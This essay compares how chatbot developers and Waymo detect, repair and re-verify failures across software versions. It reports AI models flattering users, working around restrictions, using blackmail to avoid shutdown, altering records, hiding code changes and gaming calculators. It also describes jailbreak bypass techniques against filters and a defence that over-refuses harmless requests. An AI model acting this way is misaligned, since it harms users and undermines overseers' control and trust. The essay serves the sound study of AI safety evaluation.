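On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

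Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

The other signals were favourable. The model did well on most standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. An A/B test based on approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people may approve of a model that flatters them.

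Users soon made the problem public. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. Willison (2025) heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the update. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI monitored feedback and early use for two days. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

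OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In a second account, on 2 May, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.

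In the system card for GPT-5, its next major model, OpenAI reported that early measurements in real traffic showed 69% less sycophancy for free users and 75% less for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o.

### Pausing a long-running model

Rolling back works only if an earlier version can do the job. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company instead paused access to a new model and repaired it. The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had given it to staff for limited, monitored use. It took unwanted actions that the existing release tests had not caught, including working around restrictions.

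Earlier models usually stopped when something blocked them, but this one kept trying. OpenAI's safeguards also checked actions one at a time, so a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to a result nobody would have approved.

During the pause, OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents. It found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long sessions, so it trained the new model to keep them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.

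OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged that all the ones they missed were minor. It did not publish the number of replays or the share caught. The model did not always attempt the same action again in the replays, which covered only situations where OpenAI already knew of a problem.

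OpenAI then restored limited access, and on 20 July 2026 it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. This report covers staff use of the model, not the cybersecurity test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Filters and the next variant

Because people adapt jailbreaks, a filter also has to block versions that the developer hasn't seen. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could build such a filter from very few examples. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each, and trained a filter on the imitations together with harmless requests.

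The filter reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of altered versions by 93.6%. One altered version, for example, used Morse code instead of the codes in the original attacks. When the filter was trained without the imitations, 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% when it was trained with the full set. A simpler defence that searched for patterns in the text also worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of its effect on altered ones.

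Rapid response depends on the developer noticing a jailbreak soon after people start using it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this defence may be inadequate if a single answer could cause great harm, and that attackers who know how it works may be able to design jailbreaks that evade it.

A filter can also become outdated without anyone targeting it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a filter on the first month of a dataset of jailbreaks and harmless requests spanning February to December 2023. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. When they retrained the filter every week on its own labels, with no further human labelling, it missed an average of 0.3% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests.

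This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. If the filter labelled a completely new kind of attack as harmless, retraining would reinforce the mistake. The researchers therefore built a second detector that combines a suspected jailbreak with questions a model should refuse, then checks whether the model answers them. It missed more attacks overall than the retrained filter but caught some new kinds that the filter had missed.

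*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two general ways to get past Anthropic's earlier filter. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or have the model answer in language that seemed innocent without the question. The earlier filter checked questions and answers separately, so Anthropic built one that checks them together.

Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the earlier design and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate fell by about half, but the counts are so small that a result at least this favourable to the new design would happen by chance about one time in four if both designs were equally weak.

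Anthropic then reduced the computing power the filter needed. Experts working outside the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort, but no tester in the program did. Nobody found one for the final version in more than 1,700 hours of testing.

### The cost in refused requests

A filter's success at stopping jailbreaks has to be weighed against the harmless requests it blocks, since a filter that refused everything would stop every jailbreak. The first-generation filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* refused an additional 19 of 5,000 sampled ordinary Claude conversations, or 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version of the new filter on real traffic without letting it block anything, and report a rate of 0.05%. Some of the traffic it flagged may really have been harmful.

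Even small error rates affect many people at ChatGPT's scale. If each of its 1.2 billion weekly users sent one harmless message, a filter with the 0.1% error rate in Piet and colleagues' study would wrongly flag 1.2 million messages a week.

Defences can wrongly refuse a much larger share of harmless requests when those requests sound dangerous. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested a defence that generates new rules after each attack. After learning from four families of jailbreak, it refused 9.6% of the harmless requests in a test set designed to contain misleading words, such as "kill a process" (close a computer program). The paper attributes the errors to the component that labels requests as attacks, rather than to the growing number of rules.

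### Training on the failure

Further training can fix the cases a developer tests without fixing the wider problem. Anthropic found that some earlier Claude models would use blackmail in fictional scenarios, for instance to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour in the original tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

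Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%. However, training on scenarios similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without removing much of it.

Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better. These conversations were much less like the tests, but they produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better in the wider audit.

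Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, while one earlier model did so up to 96% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 also had a rate near zero, but it had trained on scenarios like those in the test, and it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. In a follow-up study of other simulated settings, Anthropic found agents altering records and hiding a code change.

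Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI systems devise training methods for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark that the systems had not used, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large. However, public benchmarks already existed for all ten failures. When a new failure emerges in use, somebody has to describe it and build a test before this approach can be applied.

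OpenAI built tests from conversations with distressed users that its models had handled badly, then updated GPT-5. It reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to more than 90% on the mental health test, and from 51% to 98% on the test for emotional reliance. Accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, which may be a side effect of the update or noise.

These tests then became part of the routine checks before a release. In the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI disclosed that the Instant version had slipped slightly on the mental health test, though it still did better than the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Without a permanent test, the company might not have noticed the decline. But measuring a failure doesn't guarantee a lasting repair. Calculator hacking became three times as common in GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI already knew about it.

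### Compared with a recall

Chatbot repairs have no equivalent of Waymo's recall filings. In most places, chatbot failures get no public defect number, developers have no duty to show that a repair worked, and no regulator opens a query if the failure returns. The new incident-reporting laws do little to change this for everyday failures.

Outsiders therefore know about the GPT-4o case largely from what OpenAI chose to publish. Willison found the company's first account thin and thought it more notable that OpenAI had published one at all. He later criticised the GPT-5.1 system card for giving readers almost no detail about what the company's internal tests contain. Outsiders can compare Waymo's incidents before and after a remedy, but a chatbot developer can change a system prompt or filter without telling anyone.

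The lack of a recall procedure matters less when a developer can withdraw a faulty model quickly. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt on the day it recognised the problem and replaced the model within about two days, while Waymo took 12 days to install its school-bus update across the fleet. Users still had the sycophantic model for several days before the rollback finished. A developer can't withdraw an open model from people who have downloaded it.

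## Does a software or model update reset the evidence?

Every repair creates a new version of the software, and both robotaxis and chatbots change versions often. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Waymo installed three fleet-wide updates for recalls alone. OpenAI released four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Miles or conversations collected on an old version are evidence about a new one only if we assume something about how the two compare.

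### One record under three assumptions

The strictest assumption is that the updated version is a new system, so the old version's record provides no evidence about it. The most generous is that both versions fail at the same rate, so an assessor can add their miles together. Between these, the assessor can assign a probability to the updated version being no worse than the old one.

Suppose software version A has driven 300 million miles without a fatal crash, and the company has just installed version B in every car. The target is at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the rate of US drivers. The assessor is 90% confident, based on how the company develops its software, that any version is at least 100 times safer than the target. The assessor is also 95% confident that this update did not make the software worse.

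| Assumption about B | Confidence that B meets the target on its first day | Further miles without a fatal crash to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| New system | 90% | 242 million |
| No worse than A, with 95% probability | At least 94% | At least 167 million |
| Same rate as A | 99.4% | None |

Waymo drives 4 million miles a week, so it would need 60 weeks to cover 242 million miles and 42 weeks to cover 167 million. It would probably have replaced B by then. Under the first assumption, it could never collect enough miles on one version to reach 99%. Under the third, it would have enough on the first day, even if the update had introduced a serious fault.

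Under some safety standards, an update does reset the evidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the international standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They argue that this wastes relevant evidence, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability.

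### Conservative Bayesian inference

The confidence levels in the table come from conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. Few assessors could justify a complete prior. In the conservative version, they state only a few beliefs they can defend, then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

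For a single version, let *θ* be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a goal *ε*, which is stricter than the target *p*. The least favourable prior places the rate exactly at *ε* with probability *θ* and otherwise just above *p*. After *n* miles without a failure, the odds that the version meets the target are at least

*θ*/(1 − *θ*) × e^((*p* − *ε*)*n*)

In the example, the odds start at 9 to 1 and take 242 million miles to reach 99 to 1. The number of miles needed depends heavily on the assessor's prior belief. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a conventional calculation in which a car needs 275 million fatality-free miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average US driver. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer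 than the average US driver, 69 million miles are enough.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, apply the method to updates. Their assessor believes, with probability *φ*, that B is no worse than A however safe A turns out to be. If *φ* is greater than *θ* and A's record without failures grows indefinitely, B's odds after *n* miles of its own approach

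*φ*/(1 − *φ*) × e^((*p* − *ε*)*n*)

Even an unlimited record for A therefore improves only B's starting odds, from 9:1 to 19:1 in the example. If the assessor is 95% sure that the update did no harm, A's miles alone cannot raise confidence in B above 95%. The 94% in the table is this 95% multiplied by the 99.4% confidence in A.

The words "however safe A turns out to be" are essential. Salako and colleagues also study a weaker belief, that systems built like B are usually better than systems built like A. Under that belief, more failure-free miles on A can eventually reduce confidence in B. A very long failure-free record suggests that A is exceptionally safe, and the weaker belief allows an exceptionally safe A to be followed by a B that just misses the target. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this result absurd, and they recommend checking whether the assessor has left out something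 that the evidence supports.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using the assessor's beliefs about A as the prior for B can be too optimistic, even if B is certain to be better. Suppose A fails either once in 10 trips or once in 1,000, with equal probability. B fails once in 100 trips in the first case and once in 1,000 in the second, so it is never worse. B then completes 100 trips without a failure. With A's prior, the assessor would expect B to fail about once in 1,000 trips, because a car that failed once in 10 would almost certainly have failed by now. With the correct prior, the assessor would expect a failure about once in 280 trips, because a car that fails once in 100 could easily have completed the 100 trips without failing.

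These methods for comparing versions assume that neither version has failed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to records with a few failures, but Salako and colleagues left the case where an earlier version has failed to future work. An assessor therefore couldn't enter Waymo's three crashes with serious injury or death directly into the formula above.

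### Grounds for believing that an update is no worse

The assessor still has to justify the value of *φ*. Salako and colleagues give several possible grounds, including removing a known defect and adding an independent safety monitor. Both leave some doubt, because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. They suggest estimating that doubt from how often similar changes have reduced reliability. If two of a company's last 40 updates made its cars less safe, 95% would be a reasonable value for *φ*. But the company can recognise a harmful update only if the failures are frequent enough to measure, so it might miss one that doubled the rate of fatal crashes.

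Engineers can also do a change-impact analysis of the particular update, in which they list what changed, trace which other parts of the system use it, and decide which tests and safety claims to revisit. They then run regression tests, which repeat cases the earlier version passed.

Waymo's school-bus failure shows how difficult it can be to trace the effects of a software change. To anticipate the failure, engineers would have had to see that changing how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour would affect when a car classified itself as an obstruction, and that this would affect how it responded to stopped school buses.

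The analysis is even harder for machine-learned software, because retraining a neural network can change all of it, leaving no part that engineers can treat as unaffected. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes using data from earlier versions of such components as probably infeasible, because nobody can explain how they work. Regression tests are still useful because they check behaviour directly, but they cover only known situations. Even an improvement in the driving software can make the whole car less safe if the car's safety monitor cannot detect the remaining errors.

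If the grounds for *φ* are weak, a company can release the update gradually. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much further a fleet can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an accepted limit. They call this distance a confidence horizon, and each stretch without an accident extends it. A growing fleet covers the distance sooner. For example, a horizon of 40 million miles lasts ten weeks at 4 million miles a week, but five weeks if the fleet doubles.

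### Waymo's pooled crash rates

Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers combine miles from many software releases. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), at 7.1 million driverless miles Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below. A later comparison at 56.7 million miles divided the crashes into eleven types and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

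*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a separate comparison based on insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver-assistance systems, it had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively.

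The latest totals, for 271.3 million miles through June 2026, imply 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death.

The similarity between 80% and 82% is the best argument for pooling data across versions. The first 7.1 million miles make up less than 3% of the latest total, so the second figure comes almost entirely from later driving. If updates often made the cars much more dangerous, the advantage would probably have shrunk. But the comparison is rough because the service area changed and the human benchmarks may have changed too. Pooling is also justified for estimating how many injuries the service has avoided so far, because that total covers all versions.

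Waymo's overall record is a poor way to judge the current version. If a faulty release had doubled the rate of injury crashes during the last four weeks of the record, it would have added about 11 crashes to Waymo's 183, and the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%.

*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that any change in equipment, software or service area can make past crashes less useful for predicting future ones, so a company that has shown its cars to be safer than human drivers could lose that advantage with one bad update.

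A change in driving conditions can matter as much as a change in software. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a car that keeps the same software as winter turns to summer. The share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%, which supports 90% confidence that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones.

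Freeways are harder to fit into this argument because they aren't necessarily easier than city streets. They have no pedestrians at crosswalks, but a mistake at freeway speed can do far more damage. Waymo opened them to riders in November 2025, so many of its 271.3 million miles could not have shown how its cars handle a closed freeway lane. When its cars entered closed lanes in the autumn of 2026, they caused no collisions, so these incidents would not have raised the crash rate either.

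Waymo's crash rate may also be falling. An analysis of federal data in the L.A. Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that its crashes per million miles are falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. If the rate is falling, the pooled figure understates how safe the current cars are in ordinary driving. But NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025, which could account for part of the fall.

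### Misbehaviour rates across GPT-5 versions

Chatbot developers can check the three assumptions more directly, because many kinds of misbehaviour are common enough to measure in each version. Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations to forecast how new models would behave, and also published the rates they found in real traffic after each release. These example rates are per 100,000 assistant turns.

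| Behaviour | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The rate of hateful content more than tripled, halved and then doubled from one model to the next. Neither the average of the first three models (22.4) nor GPT-5.2's rate alone (17.8) would have predicted GPT-5.4's rate of 39.0. For non-violent wrongdoing, the average was about twice GPT-5.4's rate, while GPT-5.2's rate was close to it. The self-harm rate changed so little over the first three models that averaging them would have given nearly the same estimate as using GPT-5.2 alone.

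The assumption that a new model is no worse than the last failed in 14 of the study's 27 comparisons of forbidden-content rates between successive models. In eight of those 14, the rate rose by a factor of at least 1.5. On that record, *φ* for any one category would be about 48%. The largest rise, about eighteenfold for extremism, is the least certain, because GPT-5's rate was only about one case in a million turns.

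A narrow bug fix might offer engineering grounds for carrying over old evidence, but these were new models with many changes and lacked such grounds. In 14 of the 27 comparisons, the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5 in either direction, so an old model's rate was often a reasonable guide to the next one's.

Rates also changed while the model's name stayed the same. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. Differences between models were larger than the weekly variation only in the categories that varied most. Some of the weekly variation may be chance, because a week's sample is smaller than a whole deployment's. Williams and colleagues also warn that OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment. The system called "GPT-5.1" therefore changed while it was in use, and a developer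 who restarted the count only when the model's name changed would miss some of the updates.

Developers can measure common failures from scratch after an update. At GPT-5.4's rate, a million turns contain about 390 cases of hateful content, enough to measure a new version precisely. Waymo's fleet has about 27 injury crashes in ten weeks, but with that same average, chance alone could produce anywhere from about 17 to 38. Ten weeks of driving could therefore reveal a release that doubled the rate, but probably not one that raised it by a quarter.

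## How can unseen failures be estimated from those already seen?

Developers can count known failures, such as injury crashes and hateful replies, after each update. They can also use the record so far to estimate an upper limit on how common unseen failures are likely to be. They need such limits to meet ISO 21448's requirement on unknown hazardous scenarios.

### When a failure has not happened yet

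After *n* miles without a particular failure, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n* per mile, a shortcut known as the rule of three. If the failure occurs independently with probability *p* in each mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without it is about e^(−*pn*). That chance is 5% when *p* is ln(20)/*n*, which is almost exactly 3/*n*, and it is smaller at any higher rate.

Waymo's fleet drives an estimated 4 million miles a week. If a particular failure doesn't occur in a week, the upper limit on its rate is one per 1.3 million miles, or an average of three a week. Thirteen weeks without the failure would lower the limit to one per 17 million miles, and 75 weeks would lower it to one per 100 million. The conventional figure of 275 million fatality-free miles in the previous section comes from the same rule, since 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

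One occurrence raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. If the operator detects only half of all instances, a record with no detections gives a limit of 6/*n*.

The rule works for one failure, or for a group of failures that engineers list before looking at the data. It doesn't work for "every failure we haven't seen", because which failures belong to that group depends on the data. That group's count is always zero, so the rule would give the same reassuring limit even if new kinds of failure appeared every day.

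### The chance that the next failure is a new kind

The total probability that the next event belongs to a kind not yet seen is called the missing mass. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on estimating it at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good–Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events)

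The following log is invented. Engineers have sorted 200 driving errors into 28 kinds.

| Times each kind appeared | Number of kinds | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 25 | 6 | 150 |

Twelve kinds of error appeared only once among the 200 errors in the log, so the estimated chance that the next error is of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. If the log covers a week in which the fleet drove 4 million miles, the discovery rate at the end of that week is about three new kinds per million miles.

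The reason the formula uses kinds seen once can be shown with a single kind that has probability *p*. After *n* events, the chance that it is still unseen is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so on average it adds *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ to the missing mass. The chance that it has appeared exactly once is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same amount. This holds for every kind, so the engineers don't need to know the probabilities.

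The method assumes that the events are independent and that the mix of kinds stays the same. Even if both assumptions hold, an estimate from a short log is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for the least favourable mix of kinds, no method can have an average squared error below 0.25/*n*, where *n* is the number of events. For 200 events, that is an error of about 3.5 percentage points.

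The 6% is a probability that could be spread over few or many unseen kinds of error. The unseen errors might come from 18 kinds that each cause one error in 300, or from 6,000 kinds that each cause one in 100,000. Engineers might repair the 18 within months, while the 6,000 could keep turning up for as long as the service runs. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the usual results for missing mass apply only to the total, so they don't show how common any one unseen kind is.

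*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing to machine-learning systems in use, also mentions Chao's lower bound, a separate method for estimating the number of kinds of error. It squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by twice the number of kinds seen twice. For the invented log, this gives 144/8, or at least 18 unseen kinds. This is only a lower bound because thousands of extremely rare kinds would leave hardly any trace in 200 errors.

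*Blind-Spot Mass* also measures the probability of conditions that a system has met too few times to show how reliably it handles them. Good–Turing can estimate this probability. The 12 kinds of error seen once made up 6% of the log, but their estimated share of future errors is 4%, which is twice the number of kinds seen twice, divided by *n*. Kinds never seen account for an estimated 6% more, so about 10% of future errors should be of a kind that the engineers have seen once or never.

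All these figures depend on how finely engineers sort the errors. If they gave every error its own detailed description, each of the 200 kinds would have appeared once and the estimated missing mass would be 100%. If they labelled every error "driving error", the estimate would be zero. The formula also gives a scraped kerb the same weight as a fatal crash.

### What remains after repairs

Good–Turing assumes that the mix of failures stays the same, but engineers repair faults as they find them. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, use these repairs to calculate an upper bound on the remaining failure rate. They assume that people keep using the software in the same way, that engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, and that removing one fault doesn't affect the others.

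A fault that causes failures at rate *r* has an e^(−*rt*) chance of remaining undiscovered after an amount of use *t*. Its expected contribution to the later failure rate is *r* × e^(−*rt*). Very common and very rare faults both contribute little, because engineers have almost certainly removed the common ones and the rare ones seldom cause failures. The table shows this for *t* = 100 million miles.

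| The fault causes a failure once in | Chance that it remains | Expected later failures per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
| 100 million miles | 37% | 0.37 |
| 1 billion miles | 90% | 0.09 |
| 10 billion miles | 99% | 0.01 |

To find the worst case, differentiate *r* × e^(−*rt*) with respect to *r*. The result, (1 − *rt*) × e^(−*rt*), is zero when *r* = 1/*t*. At that rate, the fault contributes 1/(e*t*), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, so if the software started with *N* faults, the expected failure rate after use *t* is at most

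*N*/(e*t*)

After 100 million miles of use, software that started with 20 faults would fail at most once every 13.6 million miles. If it started with 2,000 faults, the limit would be one failure every 136,000 miles, or about 29 a week for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

The bound is therefore useful only if engineers can estimate *N*. Bishop and Bloomfield suggest estimating it separately, for example from the number of lines of code, but that helps little with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training. Chao's formula doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives only a lower limit on *N*, which could make the bound too low. If there were infinitely many tiny faults, repairs would never reduce the failure rate.

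If *N* is known, the bound is probably too pessimistic, because it is exact only if every fault has the rate 1/*t*. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the bound would be about four times too high if the rates were spread evenly over five powers of ten. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive a tighter bound by assuming that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve.

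They tested the original bound on data from an experiment with three programs that contained 31 distinct faults between them. Most times between failures were longer than the minimum the bound predicted. However, they set *N* to 31 because the experiment had already revealed that many faults, and a developer releasing new software doesn't know how many faults it contains.

The bound rises in proportion to the number of failures engineers need to find and fix each fault. If they need ten instead of one, the bound is ten times as high.

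### Is the scenario catalog complete?

Developers of driving software also want to know whether their scenario catalog is missing any type of scenario that occurs on the road. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, compare this to completing an album of football stickers. Engineers measure how often each known type of scenario occurs, then add one imaginary type with a chosen probability. They simulate random draws until every type has appeared, and repeat the simulation many times to see how many draws are usually enough.

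If the real driving data contain more scenarios than were needed in 95% of the simulations, and no new type has turned up, the engineers can stop collecting. They can be fairly confident that no missing type is as common as the imaginary one.

With 15 known types and an imaginary type that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, the simulations required 2,991 scenarios, close to the 3,000 given by the rule of three. The results are close because the imaginary type was much rarer than the others and so usually appeared last. In another example, some of the 30 known types were as rare as one in 10,000, and the requirement rose to 46,007 scenarios, mostly because the simulation had to rediscover rare types that the engineers already knew about.

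A catalog that passes this test may still lack types that a large fleet encounters often. If, for illustration, Waymo's cars encountered one scenario per mile, a missing type slightly rarer than one in 1,000 scenarios would occur almost 4,000 times a week.

The test also depends on engineers recognising a new type when it appears. Three of the four sets of frequencies that Hauer and colleagues used were invented. The fourth came from real driving data that earlier researchers had sorted into six types they had defined by hand. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that this made it impossible to discover a seventh type.

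*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) instead groups scenarios with a clustering algorithm. It also reverses the calculation, using a dataset's size to work out how common a category must be for the data almost certainly to include it. By the rule of three, for example, 30,000 scenarios would almost certainly include a category that makes up at least one in 10,000.

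Coverage of known categories is easier to measure. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, propose measures of how well driving data and the scenarios taken from them cover what a database should contain. They tested the measures on more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, taken from highway recordings, and found that coverage could reach 100% under certain conditions. But they left the question of completeness to future research, so a score of 100% does not rule out that the list of categories is incomplete.

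Even a complete catalog could be too large to test. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* estimates that developers need about ten times as many scenarios as they can simulate.

### OpenAI's search for new kinds of misbehaviour

Before examining GPT-5.4's live traffic, Williams and colleagues publicly registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at or above a certain rate. They then audited about 700,000 assistant turns produced between one and three weeks after release.

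They calculated the rate by assuming there would be at most ten new kinds of failure and accepting a 5% chance that the audit would miss one or more kinds that appeared at least ten times. Dividing the 5% equally among ten kinds allows a 0.5% chance of missing each.

The threshold is therefore the rate at which a kind has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For a rare event that appears *λ* times on average, that chance is approximately

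e^(−*λ*) × (1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2! + … + *λ*⁹/9!)

This equals 0.5% when *λ* is about 20. Twenty appearances in 700,000 turns is a rate of 0.00286%, or 2.86 per 100,000.

The audit found no new kind of failure for GPT-5.4, as the researchers had predicted. If their assumptions hold, it is unlikely that a new kind was occurring at or above the threshold rate, but the audit could easily have missed rarer kinds.

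| True rate per 100,000 turns | Average appearances in the sample | Chance of at least ten appearances | Occurrences per billion turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.86 | 20 | 99.5% | 28,600 |
| 1.43 | 10 | 54% | 14,300 |
| 0.71 | 5 | 3% | 7,100 |

A kind of failure just below the threshold could therefore occur about 28,000 times in a billion turns. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so it probably produces a billion turns in less than a week.

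The threshold depends little on the assumed number of kinds. If there could be 100 new kinds instead of ten, it would rise only to about 3.4 per 100,000. It depends more on how well the audit works. If a kind had to appear 20 times before the audit recognised it, the threshold would be about 4.8 per 100,000, and if the audit could not recognise a kind at all, no sample would be large enough.

The evidence that the audit works comes from calculator hacking. At GPT-5.4's measured rate, this behavior would appear about 246 times in 700,000 turns, far more than the ten occurrences the calculation assumes are enough.

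### Forecasting rare replies from small tests

A developer may know which behaviour to worry about but never see it in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely such a behaviour is after release using extreme value theory, the method that traffic researchers apply to near misses.

A chatbot can answer the same query differently each time, so even a query that it nearly always refuses has some probability of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measure this probability, *p*, for every query in a test set. They convert it to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), and use the ten highest scores to fit a straight line

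ln(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

where 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least *ψ*. Extending the line predicts the riskiest query in a much larger set. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by a constant factor.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.01% probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% probability. This tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *p* by 0.75, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases at the same rate bring it to 3.9, so the forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is about 2%. A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each might easily contain no harmful answer, but someone who found that riskiest query and repeated it would get one after about 50 tries on average.

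Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on all the scores.

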